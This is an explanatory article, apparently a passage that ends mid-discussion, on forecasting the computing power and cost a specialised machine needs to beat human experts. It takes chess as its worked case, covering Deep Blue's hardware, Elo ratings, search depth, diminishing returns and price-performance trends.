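# Forecasting the computing power and cost a specialised AI system needs to surpass human experts

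## The question, the units and the steps of a forecast

Machines that surpass human experts at a single task have tended to be expensive at first and cheap later. Forecasting the cost of such a machine means estimating how much computing power the task takes, what that power costs in a given year, and when ordinary buyers will be able to afford it. Chess is the best documented case because engineers published forecasts of when a computer would beat the world champion, some of those engineers then built the computers, and the results of the games are public.

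In May 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer with custom chess chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½. This was the first time a computer had won a match against a reigning champion under standard tournament time limits, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*. Nine years later Deep Fritz, a program running on a commercially available computer, beat the champion Vladimir Kramnik by 4 to 2, according to FIDE's *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006). In 2009 a handheld device scored 9½ out of 10 in a tournament in Buenos Aires, though against a field well below championship level. The previous version of its software sold for €49.99, according to ChessBase's *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz 4 in Buenos Aires* (2009).

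The cost of beating a human expert at chess depends on the date and on the expert. The supercomputer and the €50 program, twelve years apart, both give valid figures, so a figure without a date is nearly meaningless. The choice of expert matters because beating a grandmaster (the highest title in chess) and beating the world champion turned out to cost very different amounts. Deep Thought, the student project at Carnegie Mellon University that grew into Deep Blue, started with about $5,000 in seed money. In 1988 it beat Bent Larsen, a grandmaster and former contender for the world championship. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, written by Deep Thought's builders (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990), reports that Kasparov, the world champion, easily won both games against an enlarged version a year later.

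The cost also depends on the program. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, cites an experiment in which a current chess program on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old program running on hardware fifty times faster. Any estimate of the hardware a task needs therefore assumes a particular algorithm, and judging how much the choice of algorithm matters requires knowing roughly what a chess program does.

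### How a chess program searches

A chess program lists every legal move from the current position, then every reply to those moves, then every answer to those replies. Programmers measure the depth of this search in plies, where a ply is one move by one player. Chess allows roughly 10^120 different games, so in most lines the program has to stop long before checkmate. Where it stops, it applies an evaluation function, a formula that scores the position by adding up values for each side's pieces and for features such as pawn structure and control of the centre.

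The program then works backwards through the tree, using a procedure called minimax. At each position where it would move, it assumes it will pick the option with the highest number, and where the opponent would move, it assumes the opponent will pick the lowest. It repeats this until every move available now has a number, then plays the move with the highest one.

A typical position offers about 38 legal moves, so each extra ply multiplies the number of positions by about 38. Alpha-beta pruning brings this down to about six without changing the move that the program chooses. Suppose, to adapt an example of Regan's, that the program has worked out that its first candidate move is worth 3, then finds a reply to the second that would hold it to 2. The second candidate is worth 2 at most, so the program can drop it without checking whether the opponent has even stronger replies. If the program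 examines good moves early, pruning reduces the work for a given depth to about the square root of what it was, so the multiplier for each ply falls from 38 to a little over six.

A common tournament limit is forty moves in two hours, or three minutes a move. In three minutes, a machine that examines a billion positions per second can examine 180 billion. That is enough to search seven plies if the number of positions grows 38-fold per ply, as it does without alpha-beta pruning. With pruning, growth falls to sixfold and the machine can search 14 or 15 plies, the depth that Hsu and colleagues expected from a machine of that speed. A forecast for a 14-ply search that left out pruning would overestimate the computing power needed by a factor of more than a hundred billion.

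Real programs don't search every line to the same depth. A search that stops in the middle of an exchange may count a captured knight and miss the recapture on the next move, so most programs follow sequences of captures until the position settles. Later programs also search unpromising moves less deeply. Regan credits this with reducing the growth per ply to below two, but it risks missing something that a full search would have found.

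### The Elo scale

Plies and positions per second describe the machine's effort. For its strength, forecasters use the Elo rating, the scale on which chess federations rank human players. What counts on this scale is the difference between two ratings. If one player leads another by D points, the leader's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

with a win counting as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For a lead of 200 points, 10^(−200/400) is 0.316, and 1 divided by 1.316 is 0.76. The official conversion table of the International Chess Federation, FIDE (2023), likewise gives .76 for any lead from 198 to 206 points. This is a share of the points and shouldn't be read as a probability of winning: a player with 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses in a hundred games has also scored 76%.

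An average tournament player has a rating of around 1500. The grandmaster title requires 2500, and when Regan wrote, only eleven people had ever reached 2800. Ratings are meaningful only within one pool of players, so comparisons across rating lists need some care. For example, Deep Thought's rating of 2552 came from the United States Chess Federation, whose ratings have diverged from FIDE's.

### Units of speed and cost

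The older measure of computer speed is instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step of a processor, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. One million instructions per second is 1 MIPS. The IBM 704, on which Alex Bernstein ran an early complete chess program in 1957, executed 42,000 instructions per second, or 0.042 MIPS. Scientific computing and modern AI instead use the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on numbers that may have a fractional part. Speed is then measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s.

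Neither unit works well for special-purpose hardware. IBM puts Deep Blue at 11.38 billion FLOP/s and 200 million chess positions per second. That is about 57 operations per position, far too few for an ordinary program to generate and evaluate a position. Fandom's wiki entry *Deep Blue* explains that the FLOP/s figure leaves out the chess chips, which did most of the searching. To compare such a machine with a desktop PC, a forecaster has to estimate instruction-equivalents, the number of ordinary instructions a general-purpose processor would need to imitate what the special chip does.

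Peak speed, the rated limit of the hardware, can also be far from sustained speed, which is what the hardware achieves on the real task. The chip in ChipTest, Deep Thought's forerunner, could process up to two million moves per second on the test bench. When its designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu, first linked it to a chess program on a workstation, the two together searched 50,000 positions per second. After the team moved more of the search into hardware, the speed rose to between 400,000 and 500,000. Processing a move isn't quite the same as searching a position, but a price estimate for a chess machine based on the peak figure would have been wrong by a factor of between four and forty.

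Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation. A $2,000 computer that sustains 1,000 MIPS has a price-performance of half a MIPS per dollar. The doubling time is how long price-performance takes to double. If the trend holds and the doubling time is T years, a machine of the same speed as one that costs C today will cost C × 2^(−t/T) after t years. For example, the speed of a hypothetical $1 million machine will cost $1,000 after about twenty years if price-performance doubles every two years, or after about fifteen years if it doubles every eighteen months.

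### Special chips, ordinary computers and the first success

Deep Blue's chess chips were specialised chips, designed for one narrow family of computations and of little use for anything else. A commodity computer is a mass-produced general-purpose machine, such as a desktop PC, a phone or a standard rented server. The two have very different cost structures. Hsu spent six months designing and simulating his first chip and then waited four more for working copies, while the parts of the finished ChipTest were worth at most $1,000. Almost all of the expense was design cost, which the maker has to pay before the first copy works. The maker of a commodity processor has far larger design costs but spreads them over millions of buyers, most of whom want it for purposes other than chess.

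The first demonstration that a machine can beat the experts is a different event from such machines becoming cheap. The demonstration needs only one sponsor willing to pay once, so the size of the winning machine partly reflects that sponsor's budget. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, remarks that anyone willing to spend the money could have built a machine more than a hundred times faster than the one that beat Kasparov. A smaller machine might also have won. When such machines become cheap depends much more on the general price of computing and the quality of the software than on anyone's enthusiasm for chess.

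### The steps in order

A full forecast goes through seven steps, each of which produces a quantity that a later one needs.

1. Set the human standard: whom the machine has to beat, and under what time limits. This gives a target rating.
2. Measure how the rating of a stated algorithm grows with computing power. This gives the sustained speed needed to reach the target, for chess in positions per second.
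3. Convert that speed into hardware at current prices. This gives the cost today, with the design cost kept apart from the cost of each copy.
4. Compare building a specialised chip with waiting for commodity computers to catch up. This settles which kind of hardware, and so which price trend, the rest of the forecast is about.
5. Project the price-performance of that hardware. This gives a doubling time.
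6. Estimate software progress, the fall in the computing power needed for the same level of skill. This gives a second rate of decline, which multiplies with the first.
7. Choose a budget and solve for the crossing date, when the cost of expert-beating performance drops below it.

Hsu and colleagues published a forecast of this kind in October 1990, with figures consistent enough for a reader to retrace it. Their target was Kasparov, whose record rating they put at roughly 2900. They started from Deep Thought, which played at about 2600 and searched 750,000 positions per second. They planned a machine with 1,000 new chips, each searching at least three million moves per second. Together the chips could in theory search three billion per second, but Hsu and colleagues assumed one billion, a sensible discount because it is difficult to keep 1,000 chips usefully busy at once.

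A billion positions per second is about 1,300 times Deep Thought's speed. If each sixfold increase in speed adds one ply of search depth, a 1,300-fold increase adds four. Experience since the 1970s suggested that each extra ply added about 200 rating points, so the new machine would gain 800 points and play at 3400, about 500 points above Kasparov. By the Elo formula, a 500-point lead gives an expected score of about 95%. The team thought their machine might beat him as soon as 1992.

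This forecast has no budget, doubling time or crossing date. The forecasters didn't need them, because they were designing their own hardware for a single employer and wanted to win one match. The forecast still missed. Deep Blue won in 1997, five years after the earliest date they had suggested, and searched 200 million positions per second, a fifth of the planned speed. It scored 58% against Kasparov, far below 95%, though six games are too few to fix a rating.

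The speed shortfall accounts for only part of that gap. Each extra ply takes six times the work, so a machine with a fifth of the speed loses less than one ply, or under 200 points. The assumption that each ply would go on adding 200 points at the very top was more doubtful, and people disputed it at the time. Kasparov conceded that a billion positions per second might be enough to defeat most grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" In the same year Hans Berliner, who had built a rival chess machine at Carnegie Mellon, and three co-authors reported self-play experiments. They concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce championship play in any foreseeable time, which was nearly the opposite of what Hsu's team had concluded. Murray Campbell co-wrote both papers. Regan judged that Deep Blue landed somewhere between the two projections.

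## Setting the human standard and measuring how strength grows with computing power

Kasparov doubted the 1990 forecast because, he told Hsu and colleagues, the very best players should be able to prepare for a machine's special weaknesses and exploit them. Whether they can depends a good deal on the contest, because players need time to find a weakness before they can exploit it. They have very little time in a five-minute game but plenty in a match spread over several days. The forecaster therefore has to settle the conditions of play, as well as the opponent, before asking how much computing power the machine needs.

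### Which human, and under what conditions

Blitz players get three to five minutes each for the whole game, rapid players 10 to 25, and players at classical (or regulation) time limits often an hour or more, according to *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025). People who are short of time do worse mainly on complex decisions and tend to choose safer moves.

A machine also plays worse with less time. If it gets five minutes for forty moves instead of two hours, it has 7.5 seconds a move instead of three minutes. That is one twenty-fourth of the computing, or between four and five halvings. At 100 rating points per halving, a common estimate in the early 1980s, the machine would lose about 460 points. Early programs nevertheless did better against people at blitz than at regulation time limits, which suggests that less time weakened the people even more.

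The English grandmaster Michael Stean lost a blitz game to a computer in 1977, eleven years before Larsen became the first grandmaster to lose a tournament game to one. This gap between fast and slow play was still visible in 1998, when Viswanathan Anand, then second in the world, played eight games against the program Rebel 10. Rebel won the four blitz games 3–1 and the two fifteen-minute games 1½–½, but lost the two regulation games ½–1½. Those scores imply that Rebel was about 190 rating points stronger than Anand at blitz and 190 points weaker at regulation time limits, though four blitz games and two regulation games are too few for reliable estimates.

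| Standard | First met | Event |
|---|---|---|
| One blitz game against a grandmaster | 1977 | Stean loses to a computer |
| One tournament game against a grandmaster | 1988 | Deep Thought beats Larsen |
| An even score over ten tournament games against grandmasters | 1990 | Deep Thought |
| A rapid tournament encounter with the world champion | 1994 | Chess Genius knocks out Kasparov |
| One regulation game against the world champion | 1996 | Deep Blue wins the first game of its first match |
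| A regulation match against the world champion | 1997 | Deep Blue beats Kasparov |
| No more losses to people in regulation games | After November 2005 | Ruslan Ponomariov beats Fritz, the last known human win against a top program |

Stean's blitz game and Kasparov's lost match were twenty years apart. If price-performance doubles every two years, the same computing power becomes about a thousand times cheaper in that time. A forecast of the cost of "beating a top player" is therefore uncertain by roughly a factor of a thousand unless it specifies the conditions of play.

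The choice of person matters within a single event too. Each year from 1986 to 1997, the Aegon chess tournaments in The Hague matched equal numbers of people and programs. The two sides tied 114–114 in 1994, and the programs won every later year. They won the last tournament 151½–148½, but Yona Kosashvili won all six of his games against them, while the best program scored 4½. The programs matched the average participant around 1994 but still hadn't matched the best one in 1997.

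Matches are harder for a machine than single games because the opponent learns. David Levy, an international master, bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won the bet in 1978. In 1984 he played Cray Blitz, the reigning computer champion. Cray Blitz had earned an American rating of 2258 three years earlier, and Levy's international rating at the time of the bet match was 2320. Based on those ratings, the machine should have scored about 1.6 points out of four, or 1.1 if American ratings ran about 100 points higher than international ones. It lost all four games. Four games prove little, but Levy had been playing against computers for years, and the result is what one would expect if that experience was worth many rating points. His experience was no longer enough in December 1989, when he lost 4–0 to Deep Thought.

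Kasparov did something similar at a higher level. In 1996 he lost his first game to Deep Blue, then won three and drew two. Hsu seems to have learned from this. *Deep Blue chip talk* (Fotland, 1998) contains notes from a lecture in which Hsu said that speed alone isn't enough to beat a grandmaster in a match, because the grandmaster will prepare and learn the program's weaknesses. The machine must have very few weaknesses, and those must be hard to exploit.

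Regan estimated ratings from the quality of the moves alone, using a statistical model that compares each move with the analysis of a strong chess program. By this measure, Deep Blue played at 2915 in the match it lost in 1996 and at 2850 in the match it won in 1997. The margins of error are nearly 200 points either way, so the estimates don't show that the machine got worse, but they also give no sign that it won the second match by playing much better moves.

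The human standard includes how much access the player has to the machine before the match. Before the 1997 match, IBM didn't let Kasparov see Deep Blue's recent games, and the rules allowed the engineers to modify the program between games. Kramnik had a copy of Deep Fritz to practise on for months before their 2002 match, which he drew 4–4. Anyone forecasting when a machine will beat the champion should state which of these arrangements they assume.

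Once the conditions are fixed, the standard still has to be converted into a target rating, which should be higher than the champion's. If half the games are draws, a machine as strong as the champion wins a six-game match outright only about 39% of the time, while a machine rated 150 points higher wins about 91% of the time. For a champion rated 2850, the target for a fairly safe win is therefore about 3000. Hsu's team used the rule that each sixfold increase in speed adds 200 points. By that rule, the extra 150 points require nearly four times as much computing power.

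### Belle against itself

Relating rating points to computing power is difficult for a machine that doesn't exist yet. Even existing machines have played few games against people. Regan counts only a few hundred notable human–computer games under tournament conditions in forty years, with at most a dozen for any one version of a machine. So designers had their programs play against themselves.

In the late 1970s Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories did this with Belle, a special-purpose chess machine. He had Belle play twenty games against a copy that searched one ply deeper, beginning with three plies against four and ending with eight against nine. The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, which scored 5½ out of 20 against the five-ply version. Turning the Elo formula round gives the lead D that corresponds to an expected score E:

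D = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E))

The deeper version scored 80% in the first series, which corresponds to a lead of 241 points, and 72.5% in the next, a lead of 168. Regan puts the gain across the whole experiment at a steady rate of about 200 points per ply.

Thompson then ran a larger experiment, with twenty games between every pair of search depths from four to nine. This time, the gains from searching deeper shrank as depth increased. Regan places the start of the decline beyond depth seven. The gains began to shrink at a rating of about 2000, well below master level.

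The computer scientist Monty Newborn had suggested that doubling a program's speed gains it 100 points. If each extra ply takes 5.5 times the work, it requires about two and a half doublings, which by this rule are worth about 250 points. Belle gained about that much per ply between four and six plies, and less at greater depths.

Experiments of this size are noisy. A score of 15 out of 20 is compatible with a true lead of between roughly 50 and 450 rating points. Self-play also has a bias that more games wouldn't remove. Two copies of one program have the same evaluation function, so they misjudge the same positions. The copy that searches deeper covers nearly everything its opponent does, and more. A human opponent has different knowledge and blind spots, and may steer for positions where the extra ply doesn't help. A lead of 200 points over a shallower copy may therefore be worth less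 than 200 points against people.

In the early 1980s, Belle searched eight plies and played at about 2300, by Thompson's estimate. He thought a machine would need to search 12 or 13 plies to compete for the world title, though he later described his calculation as very rough. According to Fotland, Hsu said in the 1998 lecture that Deep Thought searched ten plies and that beating Kasparov required 13, which agrees with Thompson's guess. To get from 2300 at eight plies to 2850 at 12 or 13, a machine has to gain between 110 and 140 points per ply. Thompson's guess therefore fits a flattening curve much better than a constant gain of 200 points per ply.

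### Diminishing returns within one program

Faster computers later let researchers test one program over a much wider range of computing power. In one test, Houdini 3, a chess program from 2013, repeatedly played a copy of itself that could examine only half as many positions per move. The test covered eleven doublings, from 2,000 positions per move to about four million. The table shows every second doubling. The ratings assume that the full-strength program plays at 3200, but the gains don't depend on that assumption.

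| Positions per move after doubling | Gain from that doubling | Rating reached |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 303 | 1583 |
| 16,000 | 237 | 2100 |
| 64,000 | 179 | 2487 |
| 256,000 | 136 | 2779 |
| 1,024,000 | 115 | 3028 |
| 4,096,000 | 79 | 3200 |

The last doubling added about a quarter as much strength as the first. The gains shrank gradually, with no sharp bend that a forecaster could have spotted from a few neighbouring data points. Other programs level off at different amounts of computing power. In a 2021 test, Stockfish 8 gained only 14 points when its time for a whole game was doubled from 45 to 90 seconds, but the test used 100 games, too few to measure such a small gain reliably.

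Gains in strength can look more linear when measured against search depth in plies. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* cites earlier experiments with Houdini that found a roughly linear relationship between rating and search depth, but over a moderate range a gentle curve is hard to distinguish from a straight line. An extra ply also takes much less work and yields less information than it did for Belle, because modern programs search unpromising moves less deeply. In *Computer Chess Strength*, a forum thread started by jack512, a veteran member called bob estimates that an extra ply now adds about 50 points and often takes less than twice the time. Applying Belle's figure of 200 points per ply to a modern program would therefore overstate the gain about fourfold. For a doubling of time, bob gives 50 to 70 points, "a decreasing scale". His estimates are a practitioner's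 rule of thumb, not measurements, but they show why a forecaster should prefer points per doubling of computing power.

Programs that evaluate positions with a neural network also gain less from each doubling of search as they search more. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes one rated 1,658 when it moves without looking ahead and 3,251 when it makes 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase in searches added 137 points, or about 41 per doubling. A much smaller network, trained to imitate the larger one, gained 176 points from the same increase. The smaller network started from a lower rating (2,697 against 3,114), so its larger gain fits the pattern in Houdini's table, but the difference between the two gains is within the margin of error.

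### The straighter line across machines

Although each program's curve flattens, the history of computer chess looks much straighter. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected the ratings and computing power of 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019. They fitted a straight line to rating against the logarithm of computing power, which for chess they measured in positions searched. Ten times the computing power was associated with 242 more rating points, or about 73 per doubling. Variation in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in rating.

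Under the Elo formula, a lead of D points makes the leader's expected score 10^(D/400) times the opponent's. A machine with ten times its rival's computing power would have a 242-point lead, which makes its expected score about four times its rival's, or about 80%. With a hundred times the computing power, it would score about 94%. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that, in general, a rating that rises linearly with the logarithm of computing power is equivalent to a power law in this kind of relative strength. It adds that chess programs might keep improving over many more orders of magnitude of computing power, although the best ones already have all they need to beat any human. A forecaster therefore needs to know the curve only up to the target strength.

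For the chess and Houdini results to be consistent, something must have offset the flattening, most plausibly better software. The programs of 2019 ran on faster computers than those of 1980, and they were also better programs. When computing power and software improve together over sixty years, much of the software's contribution is counted in a fitted line as an effect of computing power. Neil Thompson and colleagues attribute the remaining 12% of the variation to other factors, such as algorithmic progress independent of computing power. That fairly describes what the regression leaves unexplained, but it doesn't measure how much better software contributed. They acknowledge that their statistics don't establish causation and rely instead on engineers' experiments in which more computing improves performance. Those experiments establish that computing power helps, but not that it adds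 242 points per tenfold increase at every level.

The historical line across machines is therefore the better guide to how the best chess machine of a later year will play, assuming software improves as usual. Predicting how much a faster computer will help an existing program requires that program's own curve near its present strength. Hsu's team had a mixed case because they planned both much faster hardware and a better evaluation function, but they computed their rating from speed alone.

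Even the historical line gives only a rough estimate of the computing power needed for a given strength. Individual chess programs typically lie about 180 points above or below it, which at 242 points per tenfold increase corresponds to a factor of five or six in computing power. The same researchers found almost the same slope for Go, 246 points, in a sample of 104 programs. But computing power accounted for only 49% of the variation in that sample, and a typical program lay nearly 400 points off the line. An estimate of the computing power needed for a given level of Go would therefore typically be too high or too low by a factor of about forty.

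### What became of the 1990 forecast

The forecast of 3400 assumed a billion positions per second from a machine due to play its first game in 1992. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, sustained 200 million. Three differences, based on Fotland's notes, together account for this fivefold shortfall. Deep Blue had 480 chips instead of the planned 1,000, and each sustained 2.5 million positions per second instead of three million. The whole machine also achieved only a sixth of its chips' total speed, while the team had allowed for a third.

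Testing the curve itself requires Deep Blue's actual speed, 200 million positions per second. That is 267 times Deep Thought's 750,000, enough to search 3.1 plies deeper if each ply multiplies the work by six. At 200 points per ply above Deep Thought's 2600, the curve predicts a rating of roughly 3200 for Deep Blue. Its 3½–2½ score against Kasparov corresponds to a lead of 58 points. Regan gives Kasparov's highest rating as 2851, so the result puts Deep Blue at 2910 at most. Regan's estimate from the moves themselves is 2850. Even after the correction for speed, the curve overshot by 300 to 400 points.

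About 100 of those points may come from the rating scales. Deep Thought's figure of 2600 was an American rating, and American ratings are usually assumed to have run about 100 points above international ones. On the international scale used for Kasparov, Deep Thought started at about 2500, and the rule then gives Deep Blue about 3120.

Six games, three of them drawn, are also too few to measure Deep Blue's strength precisely. It could have been anywhere from about 145 points below Kasparov's to 320 above. The upper end is about 3,170, so the match result alone doesn't quite rule out the corrected figure of 3,120. Regan's estimate has a lower upper limit, 3,040, because it draws on 205 moves instead of six results, but his method becomes less reliable as ratings rise, starting somewhere below 3,100. The 1996 match also counts against the higher figure, since an earlier version of the machine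 lost it with 2 points out of 6, which is hard to reconcile with a lead of nearly 300 points.

That leaves diminishing returns as the probable main cause, along with self-play's tendency to exaggerate gains. A rise from 2500 to between 2850 and 2910 over 3.1 plies is 110 to 130 points per ply, close to what Ken Thompson's guess implied. The extra depth alone was probably worth less, because some of the gain came from a much richer evaluation function. The Deep Blue team also seem to have lowered their estimate at some point. The 1990 article has 200 points for each sixfold increase in speed, but Neil Thompson and colleagues quote the team as assuming 200 points for each tenfold increase when planning the hardware to beat Kasparov. The lower rate gives Deep Blue about 2980 on the international scale, well within Regan's margin of error.

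The forecast correctly predicted that a faster version of Deep Thought would beat the champion, but it was less accurate about the rating and the date. The winning machine ran at a fifth of the planned speed. The plan's projected strength was so far above what was needed to win that the machine still won despite this shortfall and a large error in the slope. The five-year delay came from the time it took to build the machine and remove the weaknesses Kasparov had found in its predecessor, and had little to do with the curve.

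### Signs that a curve is being extended too far

A projection is less reliable when its target lies far outside the measured range. Belle's experiments stopped at nine plies, for example, but the billion-position machine was to search 14 or 15. A projection is also less reliable when the gain per doubling is already smaller at the top of the range than at the bottom, because the average over the whole range is then the wrong number to project. A forecaster who had Houdini's results only up to 256,000 positions per move, where it is rated 2,779, would see an average gain of 214 points per doubling and a most recent gain of 136. Over four more doublings, the average gain predicts a rating of 3,635 and the most recent gain predicts 3,323. The measured rating is 3,200, so using the most recent gain still gives too high a figure but reduces the error from about 435 points to about 125.

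A machine's nominal speed can also mislead, because a curve of rating against speed assumes that the program works equally well at every speed. In October 1989 Deep Thought's builders brought an experimental six-processor version, capable of more than two million positions per second, to the games that Kasparov won easily, and they found its play disappointing. For a game against Anatoly Karpov four months later they went back to two processors, because the software for the larger versions had defects. The machine played one of its best games for fifty moves before it blundered in a drawn position and lost.

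The game itself may also limit how high chess ratings can go, according to an argument Regan describes. Suppose that today's strongest programs could draw some fraction of their games against any opponent, even a perfect one. If that fraction is 20%, the program scores at least 10% against perfect play, which corresponds to a deficit of 382 points. No opponent could then earn a rating more than 382 points above the program's by playing against it, however much computing power the opponent had. Nobody knows the true fraction, so the argument doesn't give a usable number for the ceiling, but a projection several hundred points above the best existing players should at least be compared with it.

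The easiest way to check a projected rating is to convert it into match results and consider whether they are believable. Pierre Nolot, who commented on the 1990 article for its French edition, wrote that a rating of 3400 against Kasparov's 2800 would mean winning 24 games of a 25-game match and losing one, or winning 23 and drawing two. He asked why the team claimed only that their machine would threaten the champion when their own figures implied it would destroy him. Alliot (1990), in *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American (long)*, translated these remarks for an internet discussion group, and Hsu replied there two days later. Hsu wrote that the 3400 was "just calculated from simple minded extrapolation" and that the English version of the article should have made the team's reservations about the number fairly obvious.

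## Turning computing power into machines and money

After reading the required search speed off a rating curve, a forecaster needs to find hardware that can sustain that speed and estimate its price. Deep Blue is a good example because its builders described the hardware in detail. They wrote much less about its cost, so a budget for it has to combine a few documented figures with estimates.

### Thirty processors and 480 chips

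The 1997 Deep Blue was an IBM RS/6000 SP, a commercial supercomputer made of linked workstation processors, with chess chips added. According to Hsu (1999), it had 30 processors with 16 chess chips each, or 480 chips. IBM's history page lists 32 processors, but the Computer History Museum's catalogue entry, *Deep Blue II*, matches Hsu on both numbers.

In a 12-ply search, one processor searched the first four plies, which led to about a thousand positions. All 30 processors then searched the next four plies, which led to about a million. The chips searched the last four plies and the captures beyond them. The processors handled less than 1% of all positions, so the machine's speed depended on the chips and on how well the processors kept them busy.

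A chip took about ten clock cycles to search a position, and each cycle lasted 40 to 50 nanoseconds. That comes to 400 to 500 nanoseconds per position, or 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. The rated peak for 480 chips is therefore between 960 million and 1.2 billion positions per second, which Hsu rounds to a billion. The whole machine sustained about 200 million, or 17 to 21% of the peak.

Even 200 million is a favourable figure. In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) describe it as typical of quiet positions. The machine averaged about 100 million in positions with long forcing sequences, and 126 million, or 10 to 13% of the peak, over all searches in the 1997 match that lasted more than a minute.

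Most of the loss came from dividing one search among hundreds of chips. Alpha-beta pruning needs the value of the first move before it can cut short the search of the others. Deep Blue's program therefore finished searching the first move before it handed out the rest, and many chips had to wait. Some branches were also far larger than others, and the single master processor that distributed the work became a bottleneck.

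These losses grow with the size of the machine. Campbell and colleagues found that 24 chips on one processor did the work of about 18 single chips in quiet positions and about 7 in tactical ones. For the full machine they had only indirect evidence, which suggested an efficiency of 12% in quiet positions and 8% in tactical ones. At those rates, 480 chips did the work of 58 and 38. Twenty times as many chips therefore made the search only three to five times as fast. (These efficiencies are lower than 17 to 21%, presumably because chips working in parallel also search some positions that a single chip would have pruned.)

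The number of chips a machine needs is

chips = required speed / (speed of one chip × efficiency)

To search 200 million positions per second with chips that each search 2.5 million, a designer needs 80 chips at perfect efficiency, 240 at the one-third efficiency that Hsu's team assumed in 1990, and 480 at the one-sixth that Deep Blue achieved. Efficiency falls as the machine grows, so doubling the number of chips in a machine that is half as fast as necessary won't make it fast enough. Hsu thought that further work on the software could have made Deep Blue two to four times faster, but the team chose to spend the time on chess knowledge.

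Popular accounts have since reported the peak figure as the actual speed. The American Physical Society says Deep Blue had 128 chips and searched a billion positions per second, although 128 chips could search at most 320 million. A forecaster who used the billion figure would overestimate the computing power used against Kasparov by a factor of five. If price-performance doubles every two years, that error alone would make the forecast of when such a machine becomes affordable more than four and a half years too late.

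### Counting ordinary instructions

To estimate what the same search would cost on commodity computers, it must first be converted into ordinary instructions. Hsu estimated that imitating the chip takes up to 40,000 instructions per position. At 200 million positions per second, that makes 8 trillion instructions per second, or 8 million MIPS. But Hsu first gives 40,000 as a maximum, then treats it as an average when calculating the speed of the whole machine.

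Hsu's lecture slides, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, give a wider range, rating one chip at 25 to 100 billion instructions per second. At 2.5 million positions per second, this is 10,000 to 40,000 instructions per position, so the whole machine performs 2 to 8 trillion instructions per second.

The roboticist Hans Moravec started from existing chess programs instead. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he put their average at 16,000 instructions per position, which gives 3.2 trillion instructions per second for Deep Blue. He rounded this to 3 million MIPS. He wrongly believed that Deep Blue had 256 chips, but his calculation doesn't use the number of chips.

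| Estimate | Instructions per position | At 200 million positions per second | At the match average of 126 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu's slides, lower end | 10,000 | 2.0 trillion per second | 1.3 trillion per second |
| Moravec | 16,000 | 3.2 trillion | 2.0 trillion |
| Hsu, upper end | 40,000 | 8.0 trillion | 5.0 trillion |

The highest figure in the table is about six times the lowest. All the figures far exceed the thousand MIPS that Moravec estimated for the general-purpose part of the machine.

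In 1998 this much general-purpose computing was very expensive. Moravec wrote that the largest experimental supercomputers could do a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. Using personal computers instead was no cheaper. In *Power and Presence*, a preview of a book chapter, Moravec (1998) writes that a 1997 personal computer could do just over 100 MIPS and cost a few thousand dollars. Reaching 3 million MIPS would take up to 30,000 of them, which would cost $60 million at $2,000 each, even if running them in parallel wasted no computing power. Reaching Hsu's 8 million MIPS would cost $160 million.

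But these figures are for imitating the chip step by step, which nobody who wanted a strong chess program for a PC would do. Hsu designed the chip around what silicon does efficiently. Its move generator has a circuit for each of the 64 squares and works out all possible moves at once, though it outputs them one at a time. Hsu remarks that programmers would consider this unacceptable in software. To detect repeated positions, the chip compares the current position with each of the last 32, while an ordinary program looks it up in a table in one step. An instruction count for imitating these circuits therefore includes a lot of work that a sensible program would avoid. An ordinary program can also store positions it has already searched, which the chip couldn't do.

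Hsu's own tests show roughly how large the difference is. In early 1997 a hardware bug slowed a single chip to between 7 and 14% of its normal speed, or 140,000 to 350,000 positions per second. According to Hsu, this was about as fast as the fastest commercial chess program on a PC with a 180 MHz Pentium Pro processor. The processor ran 180 million clock cycles per second, so the program had 500 to 1,300 cycles for each position. Even at two instructions per cycle, it used fewer than 2,600 instructions per position, a small fraction of either Moravec's figure or Hsu's maximum.

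Each position the PC program examined added less to its playing strength, though. The slowed-down chip won all ten games it played against two of the top commercial programs, so at roughly equal speed its richer evaluation function made a big difference. Some of those 40,000 instructions would therefore improve play, but it is hard to tell by how much, because Hsu found that the chip kept exploiting the same positional weaknesses in its opponents.

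Deep Blue Jr., a much smaller version of Deep Blue with 24 chips, searched 20 to 30 million positions per second. It scored better than three to one against the grandmasters working on the project, whose ratings averaged in the high 2500s. Hsu concluded that it played at 2700 or more, which would have put it among the world's top ten. Even if each position took the equivalent of 40,000 instructions, the machine did only about a trillion instructions per second, and later software played as well with far less computing power.

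The least computing power that would have beaten Kasparov is therefore unknown, and an instruction-equivalent doesn't measure it. In *ROBOT*, Moravec (1998) rates each machine and animal by the smallest universal computer needed to mimic its behaviour. His figure for Deep Blue doesn't fit this definition, because he multiplied the machine's speed by the average instruction count of existing programs rather than the smallest count possible. For a forecaster, the instruction-equivalent is an upper limit on the computing power the task requires, because it is the amount needed by one method that is known to work.

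### Comparing the machine with a brain

Moravec also estimated computing requirements without using chess programs. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each signalling edges or motion in one patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images per second. A vision program takes about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement, so making a million detections ten times a second would take about a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take about 100 million MIPS.

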